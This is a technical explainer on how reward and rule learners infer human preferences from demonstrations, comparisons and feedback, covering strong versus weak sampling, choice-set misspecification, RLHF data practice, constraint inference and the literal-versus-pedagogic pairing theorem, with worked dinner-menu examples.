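P(c | r, C) = e^(b·r(c)) / Σ e^(b·r(c′)), summed over every c′ in C.

In the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model of choice, the rationality parameter b measures how reliably a person picks the better options. At b = 0 she picks at random, and as b grows she gets closer to always picking the best. Some options, such as pressing an off switch, have no reward of their own, so Jeon and colleagues first translate them into robot behaviour. Pressing the switch becomes "whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still".

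| Feedback | Who or what determines the item | Options in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person | Every behaviour she could have demonstrated |
| Spoken instruction | The person | Every instruction she could have given |
| State of a room | The person's earlier actions | Every state the room could be in |
| Comparison | The learner or its designer | The two behaviours on show |
| Reward or punishment | The learner's behaviour | Reward and punishment |
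| Off switch | The learner's behaviour | Switching off and doing nothing |

The sum over alternatives matters even for plain instructions. A robot that never moved would obey "do not go into the water", but a speaker who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. By considering what else the speaker could have said, the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere dry.

### Demonstrations by a noisily rational person

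To apply the formula to inverse reinforcement learning, suppose a dish has a reward of 1 if it is in the extension of h and 0 if it isn't. Each of the |h| wanted dishes then adds e^b to the sum, and each of the N − |h| others adds e^0, which is 1. For a dish x in the extension,

P(x | h) = e^b / (e^b|h| + N − |h|).

For a dish outside the extension, the numerator is 1 instead of e^b. For a dish inside it, dividing the numerator and denominator by e^b gives 1 / (|h| + (N − |h|)/e^b). As b grows, the last term in the denominator approaches zero, so the formula approaches 1/|h|, the strong-sampling likelihood.

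The table applies this to the 100 dishes from earlier, with the same prior probabilities. The middle columns show how much each vegetarian Indian dinner multiplies the odds of "vegetarian Indian" against the broader hypotheses.

| b | Against "vegetarian" (40 dishes) | Against "anything" (100 dishes) | Risotto's chance after three dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41% |
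| 3 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 6% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 3% |
| Strong sampling | 4 | 10 | 2.5% |

A designer who chooses this model with a fairly high b has therefore assumed something close to strong sampling, perhaps without intending to.

Setting b to 0 differs from weak sampling, although both leave the risotto at 80%. Under weak sampling, a lamb curry that the woman labels as wanted rules out every vegetarian hypothesis. At b = 0, she is equally likely to show any dish whether she wants it or not, so a lamb curry is no evidence about what she wants.

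Between these extremes, the learner allows for mistakes. At b = 3, a woman who wants only the ten vegetarian Indian dishes would pick something she doesn't want 31% of the time. If she shows the risotto after her three Indian dinners, a strong-sampling learner would be certain that she wants it. At b = 3, the chance that she wants it rises only from 6% to 29%, because the assistant thinks she probably picked it by accident.

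The effect of b also depends on the length of the menu. With 10,000 dishes instead of 100, a b of 3 would favour "vegetarian Indian" over "vegetarian" by a factor of only 1.06 per dinner, because someone who wanted only ten of the dishes would still pick one of the others 98% of the time. A b that suits a short menu can therefore make a learner nearly ignore what a person chooses from a long one.

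Real rewards also come in degrees, which gives the learner another way to explain repetition. If dal is worth 2 to the woman and risotto is worth 1, at b = 3 she picks dal about 20 times as often. A learner that considers such rewards can infer from a run of dal that she loves dal without inferring that she dislikes risotto, which a learner that considers only "wanted" and "not wanted" can't do.

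Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning don't use probabilities. Jeon and colleagues describe a form, common in early work, that only requires the demonstrated behaviour to have at least as high a reward as every alternative. The hypothesis "anything" always meets this requirement, just as it is consistent with every dinner under weak sampling. The Boltzmann formula gives "anything" a likelihood of 1 in 100 for each dinner, so it becomes steadily less probable relative to narrower hypotheses that fit.

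### What if the learner has the wrong set of options?

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about what a person could have chosen. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one because of its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

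They tested such mistakes on simulated people in four grids, each with some lava and a goal in the far corner. The person demonstrated the best route from a limited set. A robot then inferred how much the person minded lava and delay, assuming either the person's real set of routes or a wrong one. It used the result to plan its own route. Regret measures how much worse the robot did with the wrong set than with the right one. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

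| Robot's assumed set | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Too large | No | 0.228 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 | Mixed |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot's beliefs often changed too little to alter its route. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the choice was between that route and several better ones, so the person seemed to have sought out the longest path with the most lava, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

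If the person would take the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret, so the results for sets that were too small mirror those for sets that were too large. Freedman and colleagues prove that these mistakes cancel out on average when both arrangements are equally likely. They suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large set, because this makes the disastrous combination less likely.

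The woman's takeaway shows how that advice can fail. An assistant that counted all 100 dishes, when she could order only 12, became far too sure that she wouldn't want the risotto. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the missing routes weren't consistently related to the person's preferences. The takeaway's menu, by contrast, leaves out almost every dish that could have shown she eats more than vegetarian Indian food.

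A fifth grid used a more realistic gap between the person's options and the robot's. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra route produced a regret of 0.666.

The assistant also has more trouble noticing extra items on its list of what the woman could order than missing ones. If she orders something that isn't on the list, the assistant knows the list is wrong and can fall back on a cautious plan. But if the list contains everything she could order plus some things she couldn't, the assistant can't discover the mistake from her orders.

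### Comparisons and yes/no labels

For comparisons, the usual likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options:

P(x beats y | r) = e^(b·r(x)) / (e^(b·r(x)) + e^(b·r(y))).

With rewards of 1 and 0 and b = 3, the woman picks a dish she wants over one she doesn't 95% of the time. If she wants both dishes or neither, she picks each half the time. The table shows how likely she is to pick dal over three other dishes.

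| Dal against | Vegetarian Indian | Vegetarian | Anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chana masala | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mushroom risotto | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Lamb rogan josh | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Neither |h| nor N appears in these calculations. When she picks dal over lamb, the odds of "vegetarian Indian" and "vegetarian" against "anything" both rise by a factor of 1.9. The odds between the two vegetarian hypotheses stay the same, even though "vegetarian" covers four times as many dishes. If she picked dal over chana masala a hundred times, the assistant would still learn nothing about whether she wants the risotto. To find the boundary of what she wants, the assistant has to show her pairs with one dish on each side of it.

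The full likelihood also includes the probability that this pair came up. If the designer picks pairs without knowing her tastes, that probability is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule, as 1/N does under weak sampling. It still cancels if the assistant picks new pairs based on her earlier answers, because those answers are already part of the evidence.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) explain that the designer specifies the prompts and the sources of both candidate answers, and only the preference between the answers is outside the designer's control. They contrast this with maximum-likelihood training, where the examples are samples from the distribution the model should learn.

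Yes/no labels on dishes that the assistant picks work the same way. If the woman answers correctly 95% of the time, a yes to dal has the same likelihood under every hypothesis that includes dal, whatever the hypothesis's size. This is weak sampling that allows for errors. Praise is slightly more complicated, because people often judge a robot against what they expected. In Jeon and colleagues' version, a reward means that the robot did better than expected, so a woman who expected dal and got it is as likely to punish as to praise. Her reaction is then less informative, but its likelihood still has no size term.

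The choice of pairs affects the learned rewards if the model can't represent her preferences. Suppose she picks dal over risotto 60% of the time and risotto over lamb 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that she picks dal over lamb 78% of the time. If she actually picks dal over lamb only half the time, no set of rewards can fit all three rates. An assistant that mostly showed her dal against lamb would learn nearly equal rewards for them, while one that hardly ever showed that pair would learn a large gap. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever Bradley-Terry can't capture the preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on how the options were sampled.

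Comparisons can also mislead a learner that makes the wrong assumption about what people are judging. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning and compares two short stretches of play. The player may prefer the one that captures a queen because it makes a win more likely. A learner that assumes the player is judging only the moves shown would infer that the player values capturing queens for its own sake.

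Demonstrations can provide more information than comparisons, since a choice from 100 dishes can provide up to 6.6 bits and a choice between two can provide at most one. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the best feedback to request while the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning what it had learned. But the extra information from demonstrations depends on having the right set of options, and comparisons avoid the risk of getting that set wrong.

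Edits can fit either model. Suppose the assistant proposes lamb and the woman changes the order to dal. If the assistant treats this as a comparison between lamb and dal, it learns nothing about whether she prefers Indian food to other vegetarian food. If it treats dal as a demonstration, her edit favours "vegetarian Indian" over "vegetarian" by a factor of 3 at b = 3. The second reading uses the fact that she chose the replacement herself, but it assumes she could have replaced the lamb with any dish on the list.

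### Learning to write answers and learning to judge them

Developers of language models use both kinds of likelihood. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written answers to prompts. This is generative learning, because it fits a probability distribution over the answers. In reward modelling, a model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which answer people will prefer. Training a reward model on comparisons is discriminative learning, because it fits the judgements and takes the answers as given.

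Generative learning resembles strong sampling because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over k answers. If n written answers are all among the k, their likelihood is (1/k)ⁿ, so training favours the smallest set that covers them, as the size principle does. Training therefore moves probability from answers that nobody wrote to answers that people did write. A reward model's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can give a high score to an answer of a kind it has rarely seen.

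Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, showed the difference with two programs that learned their invented language. One verb never appeared in one of the word orders. A generative program, which modelled how often each verb used each order, classified the missing combination as incorrect. The discriminative program, a logistic regression, predicted that it was correct, because 27 of the 30 sentences with that word order and 18 of the 24 with that verb were marked correct. It did not treat the gap as evidence. In their later paper, Hsu and Griffiths describe logistic regression as embodying weak sampling. Such a learner is less sensitive to how somebody picked the sentences, but it needs explicit corrections to learn exceptions.

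Supervised fine-tuning isn't full Bayesian learning, though the model it starts from acts somewhat like a prior. That model already gives some probability to a huge range of answers, and a short training run may not remove much of that range. Fine-tuning also uses a single probability to represent both how often people write an answer and how good it is. People in Hsu and Griffiths' experiment could learn that speakers rarely used a word order without deciding that it was wrong, but a fine-tuned model can give a low probability to both bad answers and good answers that people rarely write.

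A method described as "discriminative" doesn't always assume weak sampling. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* criticises supervised fine-tuning for overlooking negative data and proposes a method that raises the probability of good answers while suppressing potentially bad ones. That method still compares each good answer with all the other possible outputs, so an answer can lose probability because it wasn't among the written examples.

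Developers sometimes combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model on the answers that won comparisons. Suppose an assistant repeatedly offers the woman two dishes drawn at random from dal, risotto and lamb, sometimes the same dish twice, and she always prefers dal to risotto and risotto to lamb. On average, dal wins 5 times in 9, risotto 3 times and lamb once. A model that learns to reproduce the winners will therefore serve lamb one time in nine, however much data it has, even though lamb is always her last choice. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that fine-tuning on preferred samples can fail to reach the highest possible win rate. The method assumes that the winners were sampled according to her preferences alone, but they also depend on which dishes the assistant happened to offer.

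Direct preference optimization, another common method, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It compares the probabilities of the winning and losing answers to the same prompt. Both probabilities are divided by the same total over all possible answers, so the total cancels and no size term remains, even though the model is generative.

### How developers collect feedback now

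Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes practice as of 2026, explains that developers usually try to collect preferences on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. The model therefore supplies the answers that people judge. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since it only has to beat the alternative. If both answers to a medical question omit the same warning, the comparison can't show that people would have wanted the warning.

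Some interfaces ask people to choose between two answers, sometimes allowing a tie, while image generators often show several pictures and record which one the user selects. According to *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course on the book, almost everyone reduces such rankings to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training with the Bradley-Terry model. Selecting one of four pictures then becomes evidence about pairs of pictures, and the likelihood still covers only the pictures the user saw.

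Supervised fine-tuning has changed more. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert explains that synthetic data took over from human-written answers once models of roughly GPT-4's ability could write it reliably, because it was cheaper and faster to produce. The training rule is still generative, but the answers are now samples from another model. If that model never writes blunt answers, the new model will learn to avoid them whether or not people dislike bluntness. The publisher Manning notes in its summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data that people still set the objectives and handle the hardest problems.

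Software can also create the comparisons. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one, or asking a model for a poem with and without a rule such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and labelling the poem that follows the rule as preferred. These pairs teach the model to follow a rule the developer has already chosen, but give little evidence of which rules users would want.

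Outsiders often can't tell which of these processes produced a model's training data, so they can't check whether the items were chosen independently of people's preferences. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

Feedback from ordinary use is the clearest case where the choice of examples may depend on the person's values. Many products let users give answers a thumbs up or down, but users decide which ones to rate. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of giving a thumbs up to each meal she likes, and never rates the others. If an assistant has served her ten lamb dishes, the chance that she has rated none of them is 1 in 1,024 if she likes all food, but 100% if she is a vegetarian who likes no meat dishes. A learner that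 trains only on the recorded votes would ignore this evidence.

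## What goes wrong when rules are learned from demonstrations?

A robot learning to lay a table has to learn which pieces belong on it, and may also have to learn rules such as putting the large plate down before the small one or keeping its arm away from the candles. People often teach such rules by doing the task correctly a few times, so the robot sees only examples that follow them. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) compared two likelihoods on the same demonstrations, one based on the size principle and one that ignored how restrictive a rule was. A longer version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023), added labelled failures and more tests.

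One reason to learn rules instead of rewards is that a rule can still apply when the surroundings change. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that must reach a charging tile without touching lava. Inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward function that led the agent along a safe route. With one charging tile removed, the route with the highest reward went through the lava. The rule "never touch lava" would have forbidden that route on either map.

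### Rules about time

Shah and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for saying when things must happen. Some clauses must hold throughout the task, such as "keep your hands away from the centrepiece". Others require something to happen eventually if a condition is met, such as "if there is dessert, put a dessert spoon on the table". The rest set the order of steps, such as "don't place the small plate until the large one is down".

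A demonstration satisfies a rule only if it satisfies every clause. Adding a clause can therefore rule out ways of doing the task but never allow new ones, so longer rules are smaller hypotheses.

To apply the size principle exactly, the learner would have to count all the ways of doing the task that satisfy each rule. Shah and colleagues use a shortcut. If a rule has k clauses, there are 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, and only one makes every clause true. Treating the combinations as equally likely gives

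P(demonstration | rule) ∝ 2ᵏ if the demonstration satisfies the rule.

Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies it. The size-blind likelihood is

P(demonstration | rule) = 1 − ε if the demonstration satisfies the rule, and ε otherwise,

where ε (epsilon) is a small allowance for error. The size-based version also allows for mistakes. Shah and colleagues set its penalty so that one violation would cancel the support from four successful demonstrations.

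The shortcut exaggerates the evidence for long sequences. Visiting four places in a fixed order takes six clauses of the form "A before B", so the shortcut multiplies the likelihood by 64, although four places have only 24 possible orders. With eight places, the factor is about 268 million, compared with 40,320 possible orders.

### Learning a route

Shah and colleagues compared the likelihoods on a simulated agent that had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding five threats, which appeared in new positions in each demonstration. The size-blind learner favoured simple, uninformative rules that had a high prior probability and fitted every demonstration. The size-based learner recovered more of the true rule. With more demonstrations, it also narrowed its beliefs to fewer candidate rules, but the size-blind learner did not.

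The prior helps to explain the difference. It gave each of nine "always" or "eventually" clauses, one for each threat and each point, an 80% chance of belonging to the rule. If the true rule contains all nine, demonstrations that satisfy them leave each clause at 80% under the size-blind likelihood, so the probability assigned to all nine together stays at 0.8⁹, or 13%. Under the size-based likelihood, five demonstrations raise the odds for each clause from 4:1 to 128:1, and the probability for all nine rises to 93%.

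Shah and colleagues conclude that the size principle was key to learning the correct rule from positive examples. But they compared the two likelihoods only in this scenario, where the true rule fixed the entire order. A likelihood that favours restrictive rules has an advantage when the true rule is restrictive. The agent was also following the rule, so its behaviour was fair evidence of what the rule was.

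The size-based learner did cope with looser rules. In a second scenario, the agent had to visit three of five points in order and could visit the other two at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true rule was among the learner's five most probable candidates. In a third scenario, the order didn't matter, and with ten or more demonstrations the true rule was the most probable candidate.

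Varied behaviour can prevent overfitting in such cases. Five points allow 20 clauses of the form "A before B". If the agent visits the points in a random order each time, each clause has a 50% chance of holding in any one demonstration. After ten demonstrations, the chance that at least one clause has held in all of them is at most 2%.

### Fork before spoon

People's behaviour varies less than a random agent's. In the dinner-table test, six people demonstrated laying a table 71 times in total, using up to eight pieces, including plates, cutlery and a mug. Motion-capture cameras tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. The true rule was to place every piece the meal required, keep away from the centrepiece, and put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl.

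Shah and colleagues tried two priors. The first divided the pieces into separate sequences, with no required order between sequences. The second arranged them in branching trees and tended to favour longer chains. With the first prior, the true rule was always among the five most probable candidates. With the second, the best candidate after all 71 demonstrations contained one extra constraint, that the fork must go down before the spoon, which only four of the demonstrations violated.

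The choice of prior made the difference, because with the same demonstrations, the best candidate included the false constraint under one prior but not under the other. In the first route-learning scenario, the prior that had produced the false constraint helped when there were few demonstrations, because it favored long chains. But it still hadn't recovered the exact rule after 30 demonstrations, while the other prior had.

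The likelihood also determines whether an extra clause can gain support from demonstrations that happen to satisfy it. Under the size-blind likelihood, "fork before spoon" would have gained nothing from the 67 demonstrations that satisfied it and lost support because of the four that broke it, so it could have won only if the prior strongly favoured it. This follows from the formula, as Shah and colleagues didn't report a size-blind result for the dinner table.

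A more careful measure of size wouldn't have solved the problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive a likelihood from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible about behaviour beyond what the evidence requires. Let p be the proportion of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and q the chance that random actions would satisfy it. Compared with having no rule,

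each demonstration that satisfies the rule multiplies the likelihood by p/q, and each one that breaks it multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

If every demonstration satisfies the rule, p is 1 and the factor is 1/q. This is the size principle, with size measured by how easily someone could satisfy the rule by accident. If some demonstrations break the rule, the support is weaker but may still be strong. The formula gives a rule and its opposite equal support, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also exclude any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance would predict.

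Suppose all 71 meals needed a fork and a spoon, and random placement would put the fork first half the time. The 67 successes and four failures then favour "fork before spoon" over no rule by about 500 trillion to one. This is excellent evidence that people tend to place the fork first, but the formula counts it as evidence that they are required to, when they may simply have a routine.

The evidence is weaker than this for two reasons. Six people gave about twelve demonstrations each, so many of the 71 may be repeats of one person's routine rather than independent choices. The required pieces also varied between meals, and any meal that didn't need a spoon would have satisfied the constraint without testing it.

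Shah and colleagues describe such extra constraints as harmless to the robot's own behaviour. A robot that always places the fork first will still lay a correct table, but if it used the same rule to check someone else's work, it would reject correctly laid tables.

### Requirements that came along with success

The 2023 work also tested the method on 24 simulated air-combat missions, which an expert judged against three objectives. In one test, the learners trained only on successful missions. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, classified every mission as a success, including all the failures. It had no examples of failure from which to learn a boundary, so it learned a rule as broad as "she eats anything". The rule learner did learn a meaningful boundary from the successes.

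Adding failures didn't remove every unnecessary requirement. Shah and colleagues fitted rules to the full set of missions and examined the best candidate for each objective. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, the inferred rule included this limit but also required the friendly side to destroy 75% of the enemy fighters and release its weapons. Those events often accompanied success but weren't part of the objective. The rule still scored 0.959 on the missions used to learn it, on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

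Failed missions can expose an unnecessary clause only indirectly, because a failed mission that also breaks the clause seems to confirm it. A successful mission in which the friendly side kept its losses low without destroying many enemy fighters would be more useful. The size term also has very little effect for failures. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, a failed mission that breaks both a ten-clause rule and an eleven-clause rule favours the shorter one by a factor of only 1.0005.

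### Forbidding what nobody did

Other methods start with a known goal and look for actions that the person must have been avoiding. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Boltzmann likelihood with the forbidden options removed:

P(path | C) = e^R(path) / Z(C) if the path breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise.

Scobee and Sastry's method assigns each path allowed by the constraints C a probability of e^R(path)/Z(C), where R(path) is the path's known reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that C allows. Forbidding a path that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the likelihood of every demonstrated path. The method therefore chooses constraints that remove as much probability as possible without excluding any demonstration.

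Suppose a house has three equally quick routes from the kitchen to the garden, one of them through the living room, and a robot learns rules by watching a woman who always goes through the hall. If all three routes are allowed, the likelihood of each walk is one in three. If one of the other routes is forbidden, it rises to one in two, so five walks favour that rule over no rule by a factor of 7.6. If both are forbidden, it rises to one, and the factor becomes 243. The robot would conclude that it mustn't enter the living room, although the woman may just be used to the hall.

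Knowing the reward does prevent some false conclusions. If a fourth route is so slow that she would take it a hundredth as often as each of the others, forbidding it raises the likelihood of the five walks by less than 2%. She would rarely take it anyway, so its absence is almost no evidence of a prohibition. In a test with real people, Scobee and Sastry first learned which paths people take across an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle.

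Scobee and Sastry gave all possible constraints equal prior probability, so their prior doesn't favour leaving things allowed. Later methods try to limit the number of constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual goal as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a setting that trades likelihood against the size of this set.

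A penalty that doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations only delays the mistake. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the living room being forbidden. Each walk through the hall multiplies the odds in favour of a prohibition by 1.5, so after twelve walks the robot's odds favour a prohibition.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extend the method to situations where actions can have accidental results. They prove that the likelihood is always highest for the strictest limit on risk that still allows every demonstration. If the riskiest step a person takes has a 4% chance of ending in a ditch, the learner will normally infer a limit of 4%, even if the person would have accepted 10%.

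Their test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid. The first three constraints the learner added raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains shrank after the fourth. The fifth constraint was true, but the sixth was a false one on the edge of the area the demonstrator had visited. The learner also missed true constraints further away. It had overfitted near the demonstrations and underfitted elsewhere, because paths the demonstrator had little reason to take provide little evidence either way.

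The maximum-entropy approach is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same Boltzmann formula for paths.

### When the teacher has favourites

These methods all need to predict which acceptable behaviour a person will demonstrate. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, published in October 2025, examines whether a learner can do without that prediction. The learner sees questions with correct answers and must then answer new questions correctly. A question may have millions of correct answers, just as a valid proof can be written in many ways, and the learner can give any of them.

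Maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that makes the demonstrations most probable, works well if the teacher's way of choosing answers belongs to a small, known class. But a designer may know far more about what counts as correct than about why a teacher prefers one correct answer to another. If the designer assumes only that the rule for correctness belongs to a small class, the teacher may choose among correct answers in any way.

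Under that weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail in two ways, which resemble the errors of weak and strong sampling. The first can occur when the learner allows for every habit the teacher might have. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and only 0 is correct, so the teacher always gives 0. The rule "both are correct" fits the demonstrations equally well if the teacher happens to prefer 0. The learner may then answer 1 on a question it hasn't seen, and with enough unseen questions it can be wrong almost every time.

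The second failure occurs when the learner assumes that the teacher picks uniformly from the correct answers, as simple strong sampling does. Suppose the assistant considers two unusual hypotheses about the woman's tastes. Under the first, she likes only dal and nine meat dishes. Under the second, she likes only dal and ten vegetarian dishes. The second is true, but she always shows the assistant dal. Each dinner she shows has a likelihood of 1/10 under the first hypothesis and 1/11 under the second, so maximum likelihood selects the first. If the assistant then picks at random from the first list, she gets something she doesn't want 90% of the time.

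More dinners make this worse. Fifty servings of dal favour the wrong hypothesis by a factor of 117. The theorem generalises the example with longer lists, which can bring the learner's success rate arbitrarily close to zero, however many demonstrations it has.

In both examples, the learner could give an answer that every remaining hypothesis accepts, by answering 0 or serving dal. A simple alternative to maximum likelihood is therefore to give the answer accepted by most of the hypotheses that fit the demonstrations. This works eventually, but it can be slow. With 1,024 hypotheses, it makes at least 511 mistakes in some cases.

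*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* improves on this with weighted votes. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it. It then sees the teacher's answer, without finding out whether its own was correct, and updates the weights:

- If a hypothesis rejects the teacher's answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If it accepts the teacher's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
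- If it accepts both, its weight stays the same.

The total weight never grows. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the hypotheses that accept only the teacher's answer can't outweigh those that accept only the learner's. The first group doubles in weight and the second disappears. The true hypothesis doubles in weight whenever the learner makes a mistake, so after M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the original total. With 1,024 hypotheses, the learner can make at most ten mistakes.

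This guarantee holds only if the demonstrations are correct and the list of hypotheses includes the true one. A softer version of the update allows for teachers who make mistakes. A straightforward implementation also has to store a weight for every hypothesis, which is impossible for something as large as a language model.

The method avoids the sampling assumption by looking only for an answer that is likely to be acceptable, and it may never determine which hypothesis is true. That could be enough for an assistant that orders one dinner at a time, but not if the woman asked it to send a caterer a list of everything she would accept.

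### Which mistakes can more examples correct?

Overfitting a rule means adding a requirement the person doesn't have, such as "fork before spoon", and underfitting means leaving out one they do have, such as a vegetarian's objection to lamb. The table shows how more positive examples affect each mistake.

| Mistake | Likelihood | More examples of the same kind | Positive examples that would correct it |
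|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Size-blind | Change nothing | None |
| Too broad | Size-based | Gradually narrow the preference | Enough examples that fit the true preference |
| Too narrow | Size-blind | Change nothing | One outside the inferred preference |
| Too narrow | Size-based | Strengthen the mistake | One outside the inferred preference, or several if the learner allows for errors |

With a size-blind likelihood, a positive example can make underfitting worse. Suppose the woman is a vegetarian, and the assistant starts with its earlier probabilities of 20% for "vegetarian Indian", 30% for "vegetarian" and 50% for "anything". She shows it a mushroom risotto, which rules out "vegetarian Indian" and raises the probability of "anything" to 62.5%. Seeing another vegetarian meal has made the assistant more willing to order her lamb. Only evidence of what she doesn't want, such as a refusal,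 can lower that probability.

Overfitting corrects itself quickly if the person chooses at random, because the more strongly a run of examples favours the wrong rule, the less likely it is to occur. A vegetarian who picks at random from 40 vegetarian dishes, 10 of them Indian, has a one in four chance of picking an Indian one. Ten Indian dinners in a row would favour "vegetarian Indian" over "vegetarian" by a factor of about a million, but the chance of such a run is only about one in a million.

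This protection disappears if the learner is wrong about what the demonstrator could have shown. At the takeaway with ten vegetarian Indian dishes and one risotto, a vegetarian has a 15% chance of never ordering the risotto in twenty dinners. An assistant that thinks she is choosing from all 40 vegetarian dishes would take those dinners as favouring "vegetarian Indian" over "vegetarian" by about a trillion to one. A single order of risotto would correct the mistake, unless the assistant allowed for errors and dismissed the order as an accident. Similarly, four of 71 table settings showed that the spoon could go first, but the learner's best candidate rule still ruled this out.

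## Which wrong assumption costs more?

A designer who doesn't know how a person chooses examples may still be able to work out which wrong assumption would do less damage. Milli and Dragan proved that a robot does at least as well when it fails to recognize that a person is teaching as when it wrongly assumes that they are. Their proof doesn't extend to weak and strong sampling, where either mistake can be worse.

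### Four pairings of human and robot

Milli and Dragan consider two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. A literal human does the task as well as she can, with some mistakes, and a literal robot assumes that the human is literal. A pedagogic human picks behaviour that will help a literal robot learn what she wants, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

The literal human follows the Boltzmann likelihood, so her examples are close to strongly sampled. The result therefore compares strong sampling with pedagogical sampling. None of the four agents uses weak sampling.

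The human and the robot share a payoff U, which can be the accuracy of the robot's guess or the reward it goes on to earn. If H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
- H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
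- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Only the middle line depends on an assumption about people. The human's attempt to teach, even if imperfect, must not make a literal robot perform worse. Milli and Dragan call this an "improving" response.

The condition holds in the earlier example with three dishes, where the woman is equally likely to be a vegetarian or to eat anything. She shows one dish she likes, and a strong-sampling assistant guesses "vegetarian" unless the dish is lamb. If she picks at random, the assistant is right 67% of the time. If she chooses using one round of the teaching equation, which makes someone who eats anything more likely to show lamb, the assistant is right 78% of the time, even though it isn't designed to account for her teaching.

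The two mismatches cause different errors. In the earlier grass example, a literal robot that sees the woman take the pavement is 67% sure that grass is forbidden, while a pedagogic robot is certain. If she is teaching, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak. If she is just walking, the pedagogic robot is certain of a conclusion that has a one in three chance of being false.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises the theorem as showing that a pedagogic robot with a literal human always performs worse than the reverse pairing, but the two can tie. A larger limitation is that a designer chooses the robot but not the human, and the theorem doesn't show which robot does better on average. The literal robot has the better worst case, since it never does worse than U(H₀, R₀), while the pedagogic robot can fall to U(H₀, R₁). But payoffs of 100, 60, 59 and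 58 would satisfy the theorem's ranking, and with those payoffs, choosing the literal robot loses 40 points if the human is teaching, while choosing the pedagogic robot loses one point if she isn't.

Attempts to communicate well don't always meet the middle condition either. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulated speakers who described one picture out of five. Some used fewer words because they expected the listener to consider what else they could have said. The listener did this, but it had learned the words' meanings imperfectly. It picked the right picture 81.2% of the time with these speakers, compared with 85.6% with speakers who expected less of it. A woman who overestimates what her assistant can work out could similarly teach it less by being concise.

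### What happened with real people?

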